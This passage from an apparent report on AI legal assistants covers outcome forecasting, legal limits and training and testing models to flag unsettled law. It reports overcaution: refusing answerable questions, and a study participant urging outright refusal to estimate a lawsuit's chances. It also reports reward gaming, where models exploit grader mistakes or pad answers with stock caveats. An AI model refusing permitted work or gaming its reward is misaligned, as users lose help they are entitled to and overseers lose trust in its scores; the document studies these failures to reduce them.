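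A range of 50% to 70% would include the threshold, so the legal point would deserve more work. She could pay a specialist for an opinion on it or ask the customer for more money. A small error in her estimate would cost her little. If her true chance is 60%, continuing is worth $66,000 on average, $4,000 less than the offer.

The calculation also shows how much her other assumptions matter. This table shows how likely she must be to win the legal point for continuing to be worthwhile on average.

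| Chance of proving the facts | Offer of $50,000 | Offer of $70,000 | Offer of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

If the chance of proving the facts is 60% and the offer is $90,000, going to trial only matches settling when the law is certain to favor the client. The lawyer's 80% estimate of proving the facts therefore needs as much scrutiny as the legal question. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the 2010 study overestimated their chances by about 13 percentage points on average. If this lawyer has done the same and the real figure is 67%, the threshold at $70,000 rises to about 75%.

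The average outcome doesn't show whether the supplier could survive a loss. At the 62.5% threshold, her overall chance of winning is 50%, so if she continues, she is as likely to lose $30,000 as to end up with $170,000. A large company that faces many such disputes can accept those odds, but a small business that would close after losing $30,000 should probably take the $70,000 even if its chances are somewhat above the threshold. The assistant should also ask whether the customer could pay a judgment and whether the supplier's lawyer takes a share of any award. In England, the assistant would have to redo the calculation because the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs.

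A short answer to the supplier could read:

> The offer looks better than a trial, unless you have a strong reason to expect a win on the contract term. If you have an 80% chance of proving the facts, you'd need more than a 62.5% chance of winning on that term for a trial to pay better on average. No court in your state has interpreted it, and I think the arguments are close to even. Before you accept, you could ask for more than $70,000. How badly would losing another $30,000 hurt your business?

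### Legal limits on forecasting

Some forecasts may be illegal even if they are accurate. In 2019, as part of a wider justice reform, France banned the profiling of individual judges. USM (2025), a French judges' union, identifies the reform as Law 2019-222 of 23 March 2019. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, prohibits reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, and attaches criminal penalties. The blogger pommedeterresautee, in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, recounts that an official mission had worried that litigants would score judges and choose courts accordingly, and that justice would be damaged if people thought results depended on the judge.

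A ban in these terms would rule out Stiglitz's method, which predicts how named judges will vote, but would allow forecasts based on the facts and legal issues of a case. The ban may reduce accuracy only slightly in ordinary litigation, since Lera and colleagues found that the records of judges and law firms added little once their model had the filings and similar cases. However, the amendment covers both the purpose and the effect of reusing the data, so linking a court's statistics to its only judge could also be prohibited. A developer serving French users would need advice on the current law.

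The ban also disadvantages people without a local lawyer. Experienced lawyers know the habits of the judges they appear before and can tell their clients about them in private, so their clients keep an advantage if software cannot publish the same information. Whether this inequality outweighs the pressure on judges is a political choice, and an assistant should follow the law of the country where it operates.

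US states restrict who may give legal advice, and many make it a crime to do so without a license, although anyone may share general legal information. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reproduces examples from guidance for Texas court staff. A clerk may explain how to file a small claim, but may not say whether a small claim would be better than an ordinary civil action. The distinction is not always so clear. In 1966 a Connecticut court found that a booklet on trusts and tax gave legal advice.

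Answering "Will I win?" means applying the law to one person's facts, which is much closer to giving advice than to giving information. How the rules on legal advice apply to a company whose software answers the question is contested. The risk is lower when the user is a lawyer, because the lawyer takes professional responsibility for what reaches the client. Developers who build on another company's model must also follow that company's usage policy, which may restrict personalised legal advice more than the law does.

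### What twenty legal experts recommended

In August 2023 Cheong and colleagues held seven online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers, law professors and law students in the United States. They collected 33 questions that members of the public might ask a chatbot, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. Each expert chose a few questions and considered seven kinds of response, from a content warning or refusal to a recommended course of action. The experts could also propose their own responses.

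Most experts preferred a middle option, such as giving relevant legal information or helping the user work through the question. Few wanted the chatbot to recommend actions, and nobody chose the content warning. Experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personal answers. Many of the experts liked the idea of a chatbot that asks follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting.

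In the University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, four participants said that a chatbot should not estimate a user's chance of winning or speculate about a ruling, and two opposed any weighing of risks against rewards. One participant thought a chatbot should refuse outright to answer "could I win a lawsuit" because the answer requires human judgment. Participants as a whole agreed little on how chatbots should respond.

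These objections deserve weight, but they come from a small group that included no clients and was reacting to the chatbots of 2023. Some, such as the objection that chatbots invent cases, become weaker as the technology improves. Others would apply even if a chatbot's forecasts were perfect, because it has no professional duties and its provider may disclaim liability for bad advice.

A ban on weighing risks against rewards would rule out the supplier's settlement calculation, which seems too strict because the arithmetic is simple and she can change every number in it. The objection applies more strongly to the sample answer's statement that the arguments are "close to even." Where local law forbids that kind of judgment, an assistant could give the formula and the arguments on both sides and let her choose the figure.

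The experts also warned that conversations with a chatbot usually lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, so an opponent may be able to obtain them through a court order. In settlement talks, a user who types in her weakest evidence and the lowest offer she would accept could be revealing both to the other side. The assistant should warn her before asking for such details. It can also give her the formula to fill in privately.

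### What refusal costs

Refusing to forecast protects users from bad predictions, but the supplier still has to accept or reject the $70,000. If she can't afford a lawyer, she will probably guess. Her opponent may have a forecast, since insurers, litigation funders and companies that frequently sue can pay for one. Lera and colleagues warn that prediction may strengthen the side that already has the advantage. Routine claims in state courts often set such companies against people without lawyers, and a public chatbot that always refuses to forecast does nothing to reduce that imbalance.

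Bad forecasts also harm people, and those people are hard to identify. A worker who is told she has a 30% chance of winning may drop a claim that she would have won, and no court record will show the mistake. Someone whose chances are overstated may instead reject a fair settlement offer and pay for a trial.

When an AI legal assistant is helping someone without a lawyer, it should decline to give a numerical prediction if the conditions for making one are missing, but still help with the decision. Often the most useful forecast needs no statistics. A tenant who asks whether she will win an eviction case should first be told that she will probably lose by default if she misses the hearing or the deadline to respond, however good her defence is.

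## Training a model to recognise and report unsettled law

An assistant's software can run searches and lay out the screen, but a language model writes the answer, and it learns how to answer in training. Late in training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. They have the model answer many questions, score each answer, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring gives no credit for "the courts disagree", training will make that answer rarer.

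### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam on which students gain by guessing. They prove that withholding an answer is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Adding a search tool doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search is inconclusive.

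Suppose a test includes a question on how federal law treated sexual orientation discrimination in 2019 in a circuit that had not ruled on the issue, and the answer key uses the Supreme Court's 2020 decision. A model that accurately described the circuit split would score zero, while one that guessed "it was illegal" would get the point.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. At *t* = 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. With a 95% chance, its expected score is 0.5, so it should answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that these three types of response are incomplete, since a speaker can also hedge, leave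 out a doubtful detail or ask a question. This is a serious limitation for legal advice, because "I don't know" is a poor answer when the courts are known to disagree.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score gives credit for expressing the right amount of doubt. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Imagine a set of open questions that courts decide for the employer 60% of the time. One model always gives the employer a 95% chance, and another always says 60%. Their average scores are:

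- **Always 95%:** 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625
- **Always 60%:** 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Plain accuracy rates the two models the same, because both favour the employer every time and are right 60% of the time.

Always saying 50% would score 0.25, almost as good as the 0.24 for always saying 60%, so it takes many questions to distinguish a model with slight insight from one with none. A forecaster who can't tell these cases apart can't expect to score better than 0.24, so developers should compare Brier scores only on the same set of questions.

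### Where the training examples can come from

A model needs labelled examples of open and settled questions. It can't supply the labels itself, because giving the same answer each time it is asked is only weak evidence that the law is settled. Developers can base the labels on several kinds of evidence that courts and lawyers leave.

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split votes | The share of judges on each side | Judges may agree on the law and differ over the facts |
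| Dissents | A written argument for each side | The decision may have settled the point |
| Circuit splits | Conflicting authority, sometimes with a later resolution | The label depends on the date and the user's court |
| Expert disagreement | Labels for questions that never reached a court | Experts are expensive, and some disagreements are mistakes |
| Matched pairs | A settled and an open version of one question | Lawyers must write and check them |

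Work on split votes began with the European Court of Human Rights, which reports how its judges voted on each alleged violation. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) collected the votes from about 11,000 cases. The judges split on only about 7% of the 17,604 alleged violations, often with a single dissenter. To their knowledge, Xu and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether a legal model's confidence matched human judgments.

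The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model, on older cases to predict from the facts whether the Court would find a violation, then tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. Its F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, was 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split ones. The cases that divided the judges were therefore also harder for the model, but among those cases, the difficulty for the model had almost no relation to how evenly the judges had split.

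Xu and colleagues then trained the model on vote shares, so a six-to-one vote became a target of about 86% instead of 100%. On split votes, this only reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes from 41.0 to 40.7 points, and the F1 score dropped to 46.2. They also tried making every prediction less extreme. That made the model less overconfident on split votes, where the gap fell to 28.3 points, but underconfident on unanimous votes, where it rose from 25.1 to 37.2. The test included only 112 split votes, and LegalBERT is far weaker than current models, so the approach may be worth trying again.

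A split vote is a better label for a hard case than for unsettled law. In one study, judges disagreed more when the applicant was vulnerable, and slightly less in the "key cases" that the researchers had expected to raise the newest legal issues. The researchers concluded that the disagreements came mainly from the social and political setting of the cases.

Later work uses more detailed evidence. The federal appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected each have a majority opinion and a dissent, so a model can learn what each side argued as well as how many judges agreed. Zheng and colleagues collected annotations that distinguish mild disagreement from strong disagreement.

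Matched pairs are probably the most useful training examples for an assistant. For example, a cashier harassed by a customer can ask the same question in Denver, where the Tenth Circuit has settled it, and in a circuit with no ruling. Because the wording is identical, the model can't learn to add caveats whenever it sees a word like "harassment" or "reasonable", and has to use the jurisdiction and the authorities instead.

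### Leaks, hindsight and changing law

Developers who train a model on past cases have to deal with three problems:

- **Leaked outcomes.** The model may already have read the decision it is supposed to predict. A reward for accurate probabilities would then teach it that 99% confidence is appropriate on questions that were open at the time. Changing the parties' names helps, but a famous dispute remains recognisable. Cases decided after the model's training data ends are safer, though there are fewer of them.
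- **Hindsight.** The facts in a published judgment can hint at the result, so the parties' early filings are a better source. Lawyers who label an old question should see only the authorities that existed on its date.
- **Changes in the law.** An example from 2021 that followed *Chevron* was correct at the time but became wrong when the Supreme Court overruled that case in 2024.

Training on dated research files reduces the last problem. A developer could give the model the 2019 appellate decisions on sexual orientation and label the question a conflict, then add the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling and label it settled. The model would learn to determine the state of the law from the documents, a skill that stays useful after the law changes.

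### Fine-tuning on expert-written answers

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which lawyers write good answers and developers train the model to reproduce them. The examples should include plenty of settled questions with short, direct answers, or the model will learn to hedge everywhere.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested a version of this on a small model, using about 4,600 examples written by a larger model instead of by experts. The unanswerable questions lacked a necessary fact, contained a false premise or had no known answer. Before training, the model declined 9.4% of them and correctly explained the problem in 0.6%. After training, these figures were 51.9% and 37.0%. Fine-tuning on many more examples raised them to 78.4% and 63.6%, but the model also refused 24.1% of the questions it could have answered.

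Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that teaching refusals directly can make a model memorise what questions that call for refusal look like. They instead trained models to compare two attempts at a mathematics problem and say which reasoning was more trustworthy. Some pairs matched a correct attempt by a smaller model with a wrong one by a larger model, so that size and polish were unreliable clues. For a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), this extra training stage improved the abstention score by 5.6 points and the mathematics score by 2.2 points over the standard method. A legal version could pair a plain memo that covers both sides of a circuit split with a polished memo that covers only one side.

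### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the Brier score into reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and states its confidence *q* that the answer is right. The program then checks the answer and calculates:

reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 95% confidence earns 0.9975, while a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.9025.

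Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. With both, the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability, *p*. That average reward is *p*². On the questions that go the employer's way 60% of the time, choosing the employer and stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36. Choosing the employer at 95% gives 0.2375, and choosing the worker at 40%, the true probability, gives 0.16.

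The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 factual questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Ordinary right-or-wrong training produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 37 percentage points on average. The new reward produced 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On unfamiliar kinds of question, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. This is a large improvement, but a 21-point gap is still too wide for a client weighing a settlement. A legal assistant would need to be trained and checked on legal questions specifically.

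*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends it by training models to reason about several possible answers instead of one. This suits law well, because a lawyer may want a probability for each of three readings of a statute.

### Rewarding justified abstention

After fine-tuning their small model, Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for explaining why it couldn't answer. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the scoring was:

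| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | (none exists) |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A second model compared each explanation with a reference explanation. The trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions and correctly explained 55.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% before any training to 57.2%, and its false refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

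The penalty for refusing answerable questions was essential. Without it, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. A legal assistant trained without such a penalty would probably often describe settled law as unsettled.

The scoring still favours some guesses. Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that a question is answerable, and would have a 60% chance of answering correctly if it is. On average, guessing scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while abstaining with a perfect explanation scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. A developer could correct this by also subtracting points for wrong answers.

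In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to law by training reward models, which score other models' answers during training. They started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question they assembled sets of ten passages, some with the passage that supported the answer and some without it. Four models wrote answers, and another model judged them. When the supporting passage was missing, the preferred response was to abstain.

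The best training raised one reward model's agreement with these preferences from 59.3% to 84.9%. Most of the gain depended on correcting for length, because abstentions were often shorter than unsupported answers and the scoring method was sensitive to length. Training on the original legal pairs raised agreement by 2.6 points, compared with 22.5 points after the researchers rewrote the responses to similar lengths.

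The same model improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about US housing statutes and from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar exam questions, so some of the skill carried over to another country. Lawyers did not check the judging model's labels, and the researchers did not test whether the reward models lead to better legal answers. The experiment also concerns the model's uncertainty rather than unsettled law, because removing a passage from a file does not change how settled the law of Victoria is.

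### Using expert rubrics as rewards

A rubric can reward parts of an answer that would be missed by checking only for a single correct result. Lawyers write criteria for each question, such as "identifies the Tax Court's contrary rule" or "identifies which court's decision binds the user". Another model checks the answer against each criterion, and the total score becomes the reward. PRBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, already contains such rubrics for law.

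Rubric criteria should be specific. A criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" would reward a stock sentence about the law being complex, and reinforcement learning would soon teach the model to put that sentence in every answer. The rubric should also deduct points for describing a settled rule as disputed. The checking model can make mistakes that the trained model learns to exploit, so Liang and colleagues chose a strict checker during training and a different, stronger model for the final evaluation.

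### Stating the cost of errors in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. Whether the friend should answer depends on what the friend knows and how harmful a mistake would be.

The prompt includes a request for the model to state its confidence, the payoffs, and five principles about honesty and evidence. In the main test, a correct answer was worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4. A model that maximised its expected score would answer only when its probability of being right, *p*, was above 70%, because only then does the expected score for answering, 2*p* − 1, exceed 0.4. The payoffs appeared only in the prompt and did not change the model itself.

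On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the time, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong. When the researchers made it guess on the questions it had skipped, they found that it had withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and kept 81% of those it would have got right. Simply permitting the model to say "I don't know" was cruder, because GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions and a small Llama model answered almost none.

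When the penalty for an error rose from 1 point to 100, the model could maximise its expected score only by abstaining unless it was more than 99% sure, but its behaviour hardly changed. Raising the reward for abstaining had much more effect. A lawyer therefore can't assume that writing "my client could lose the house if you get this wrong" will make the model proportionately more careful.

Training can also lock a model into the wrong level of caution. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained with one fixed penalty for errors generally needs retraining when the consequences of errors change. The paper proposes training a model to follow a stated confidence target instead, which would suit clients with different amounts at stake.

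*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a way to build a prompt's effect into a model with little training. Li and Gu used one arithmetic problem about a payphone call, with the opening price per minute missing. They told one copy of the model to abstain if the problem was unanswerable, then adjusted a second copy without that instruction ten times so that its word choices moved closer to the first's. With a model of 4 billion parameters, correct handling of unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% from the instruction alone. The improvement extended to questions in history and science. False abstention rose from zero to 3.2%.

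When the researchers restored the missing price and trained on that version, the gain disappeared. This suggests the model learned from the missing information and not from the problem's wording, which supports using matched pairs. A fair legal test would need pairs in which the facts are complete and only the state of the law differs.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that earlier results don't establish whether retraining or prompting will work better for a particular model. Developers should try a prompt first because it takes little effort.

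### Does reasoning training make models worse at this?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two models trained to reason at length before answering were, on average, 24% worse at abstaining than their original versions. The reasoning versions often mentioned doubts in their working but still gave a definite answer. In a third model, the early stages of training generally improved abstention, but reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers reduced it.

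Most models did well on questions with no known answer. Of the groups tested, these questions are the closest to unsettled law, but they may be easier to spot than a legal question that looks ordinary until somebody finds a conflicting decision from another circuit. The models did much worse when a question lacked necessary facts, as requests from self-represented litigants often do.

Newer models vary widely in how often they abstain, and they are still not very good at choosing when to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice science questions. When a correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one should have raised abstention sharply, but the average increase was only 5 percentage points. The largest increases were about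 11 points, for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Longer reasoning hasn't clearly fixed the problem either. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less from unsuitable robot tasks as their reasoning effort increased. More encouragingly, Zheng and colleagues found that all ten of their models hesitated more as human annotators disagreed more. Together, the newer results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models overconfident, but they do give developers reason to measure abstention before and after each stage of training.

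### What these methods miss

A calibrated probability doesn't explain why a question is open. The search may have been limited, the circuits may be split, or the facts may be disputed. If each kind of question turns out one way 60% of the time, a model that assigns that outcome a 60% probability gets the same Brier score on all three kinds. Damani and colleagues note that their reward doesn't distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty caused by limited information.

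Rewards for caveats can produce false doubt. If every mention of disagreement earns points and none loses any, the model will find disagreement everywhere.

### A proposal for a combined reward

A developer could score the parts of a legal answer separately, as in the scheme proposed below. None of the studies described here has tested the whole scheme.

Lawyers would first label each training question as settled or as one of the kinds of open question. They would also list the main authorities on each side and phrase the issue as a fixed statement, such as "no gift tax is due". Several lawyers should do this independently, to show where they disagree. The reward would be:

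reward = classification + authorities − Brier penalty

- **Classification** is 1 for the correct label and 0 for recognising an open question without saying why it is open. It is −1 for calling an open question settled or a settled one open.
- **Authorities** is the share of the listed authorities that the answer cites and describes correctly, taken from whichever side it covers worse. An answer that covers only one side of an open question therefore gets 0. For a settled question, only the controlling authority counts.
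- **Brier penalty** compares the stated probability with the later ruling. An answer without a probability counts as 50%. If no court has ruled since, the developer leaves this part out.

Because the statement is fixed, the model can't earn an easy score by inventing an absurd answer and giving it a probability of zero.

The three answers to the 1975 gift tax question show how this would work. Suppose the falsely certain answer gives a 95% chance that no tax is due, and the good answer gives 60%. The Supreme Court later ruled that tax was due in such cases.

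| Answer | Classification | Authorities | Brier penalty | Total | Total if the Court had ruled the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely certain | −1 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.90 | −1.00 |
| Uselessly hedged | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.84 |

The good answer scores highest whichever way the Court rules, so the model isn't penalised for leaning towards the side that later loses. A model that hedges on every question would lose points on settled ones. On the minimum age for a president, the hedged answer would score −1.25 and a plain answer citing the Constitution about 2.

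The equal weights are only a starting point. A developer might punish false certainty more heavily in an assistant for self-represented litigants.

Researchers have tested parts of this training on legal tasks. Stiglitz's model, trained on past Supreme Court cases, gave well-calibrated forecasts for one term, but training on vote shares from the European Court of Human Rights barely worked. Franzone and colleagues trained reward models to prefer answers supported by the supplied legal passages, but did not require authority on both sides. Classifying legal questions as settled or open has the least evidence behind it. Zheng and colleagues measured hesitation about judges' philosophies but did not train a model to classify questions this way. Training one would be a sensible first experiment, because a few hundred matched pairs, checked by lawyers, could show whether the model learns the difference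 or only learns to hedge.

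## Testing whether an assistant handles unsettled law well

Published tests cover parts of a legal assistant's job, such as researching a legal question or noticing that an authority is missing. None of those described here reports separate rates for false certainty and false doubt, so developers would need a new test to measure both.

### Research questions with agreed answers

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to everyday legal research. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions about US law, each with a model answer and a rubric of about nine criteria. Thirteen AI models researched the questions using web search and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its citations passed a check.

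The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions. The grading is strict because an answer must meet every criterion to pass. A model that met each of nine criteria 91% of the time would pass only about 43% of questions if its misses were independent. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%. But many failures were serious, and across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important criteria.

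Models did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities, passing 20.4% of those questions and 29.9% of the rest. Longer rubrics don't explain the gap, because the reconciliation questions had slightly fewer criteria on average. By contrast, models passed 28.7% of questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, close to their overall rate.

The reconciliation group is only a rough guide to how well models handle unsettled law. Of its 116 questions, 71 involve several legal regimes that interact and 48 compare jurisdictions, even though the law in each jurisdiction may be clear. The most relevant subgroup has only 27 questions, which are about whether courts agree or disagree. Models passed 17.9% of them, but with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%.

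Newer models do better overall. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had fallen to 25th with 43.75%. The leaderboard breaks down scores by question type for only 14 models, which don't include the current leaders. Those 14 had a pass rate of 20.7% on reconciliation questions and 28.4% overall. These figures don't show whether the current leaders also do worse on reconciliation questions than they do overall.

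A high score on this benchmark also doesn't rule out false certainty. Drozdov and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and acknowledge that this leaves out "judgment under uncertainty". They suggest that future tests measure when a model expresses doubt, asks for clarification or defers to a person.

### Rubrics that mention uncertainty

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) grades how models handle uncertainty. Experts wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each of its 500 legal tasks. One category of criteria, "Handling Uncertainty", rewards an answer for stating its assumptions, asking follow-up questions, or explaining how the law applies to different sets of facts. GPT-5 scored highest in this category among the six leading models compared.

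That category mainly measures how a model handles missing facts. An assistant could score well by asking a tenant which state she lives in, even if it never mentioned that the courts there disagree about her lease.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction better. Its benchmark has 649 questions about Chinese law, most of them based on real requests for advice. Before writing the rubrics, legal experts agreed that a model should ask for more information if that would remove the doubt, acknowledge the doubt if it would remain, and give a definite answer if the law is clear.

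In one question, an admirer repeatedly sent a person money and later sued to get it back, claiming it was a loan. The user asks how likely the claim is to succeed. The rubric gives six points for concluding that the claim will probably fail but that the court might order partial repayment. It deducts eight if the answer accepts without question that the parties had agreed on a loan.

Chen and colleagues don't report a separate score for handling uncertainty. They spread the relevant criteria over six broader dimensions, including legal accuracy. The best model scored 69.5% on legal accuracy, but that score doesn't show how well it handled uncertainty.

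Their quality control could also have removed some useful questions. They flagged a question if a smaller Qwen model scored better on it than a larger one, and dropped it if a revised rubric still didn't separate strong answers from weak ones. This assumes that larger models give better answers. If larger models are sometimes more prone to false certainty, the filter could discard questions that reveal it.

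### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested whether models notice when none of the authorities in front of them fits. The test uses CaseHOLD, a collection of passages in which a US judge cites a case and summarises its holding. The model sees each passage without the summary and chooses from five possible ones. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir also replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

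In one passage, a court refused to give an appellant a remedy that looked better only in hindsight. All six generative models chose the substituted holding, which concerned claims and remedies that a party had not pursued in time.

Demir also tested four decision models. These are built on language models too, but they return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. This table shows six of the ten models. The last column, calculated from Demir's figures, also counts the times a model chose a wrong holding when the right one was on the list.

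| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Wrong holdings, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

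Jev was the most cautious when the authority was missing, but it gave almost as many wrong holdings overall as Gemini because it chose the wrong holding more often when the right one was available. It also abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

Accuracy on the original five-option questions was a poor guide to caution. pplx-decider scored 88.1% on them and Gemini 88.2%, and pplx-decider cost about 1/55 as much. But when the right holding was missing from the options, pplx-decider chose a wrong one much more often than Gemini did.

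Using the two models together reduced wrong citations. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent the other questions to a person. On the 3,720 questions used to compare such combinations, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. The wrong citations that remained were cases where both models chose the same wrong holding. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but unnecessary reviews, where a person had to check a question although the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

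Demir then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, that a law firm could run on its own computers without sending client documents to another company. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
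| Trained on the correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |

Learning from Jev made the small model behave much like Jev, without any human labels. The untrained version had the lowest error rate in the first column only because it abstained on most questions, yet it would rank first in a test that reported only that column.

Demir used minimal reasoning settings and only one prompt for each type of model, so another set-up might give better results. The test also covers only one way authority can be missing. It doesn't measure whether a model can detect that a case is no longer good law or comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or whether it would report a conflict after finding authority on both sides.

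### How sure should a model be before it commits?

A wrong citation usually does more harm than an unnecessary review, so Demir weights the two errors differently:

cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation. Per 100 questions, the total harm, measured in unnecessary reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for Gemini checked by pplx-decider. The check is worthwhile when *k* is above about 1.1, which means a wrong citation need only be slightly worse than an unnecessary review. At *k* = 5, the totals are 95.0 without the check and 59.7 with it. At *k* = 10, the best approach for most pairs of models sends more than half the questions to a person and leaves wrong citations on about 2% of questions or fewer.

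The same formula can tell a model when to answer a single question. Suppose that:

- the model's probabilities are well calibrated;
- a person who reviews the question always gets it right;
- the only doubt is whether the model's preferred holding is right or the right one is missing.

If *p* is the probability that the preferred holding is right, committing to it costs *k*(1 − *p*) on average. Abstaining costs one unnecessary review if the holding was right, so its average cost is *p*. The model should commit when *k*(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, which means:

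*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

| *k* | Commit only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |

If another holding on the list might be right instead, the threshold is a little lower, but never below 1 − 1/*k*, which is 80% for *k* = 5.

Demir knows of no measured value for *k* in legal research, so a firm has to choose its own. If a lookup costs $50 of a lawyer's time and a wrong citation costs the firm $1,000 on average, *k* is 20 and the model should be at least 95% sure. The calculation is less suited to self-represented litigants, who may have nobody to review the question.

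The rule also applies to calling a question settled. If false certainty is five times as bad as false doubt, an assistant should call a question settled only if it is more than 83% sure. If it is less sure, it could still say that the law is probably settled but that it found one decision that went the other way.

### Designing a better test

A developer could start with 200 test questions. Eighty would be about unsettled law, and each would be paired with a question in nearly the same words that has a settled answer. The other 40 would be ordinary settled questions, such as a shopkeeper's question about sales tax, to catch needless hedging.

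The two versions of a pair can differ in place, as with the cashier's question about harassment, in date, or in one fact. To vary the date, a worker in a circuit that had not ruled on sexual orientation could ask the same question before and after the Supreme Court's 2020 decision. To vary a fact, one user could ask whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park covers a motor-car, and another could ask about a toy car.

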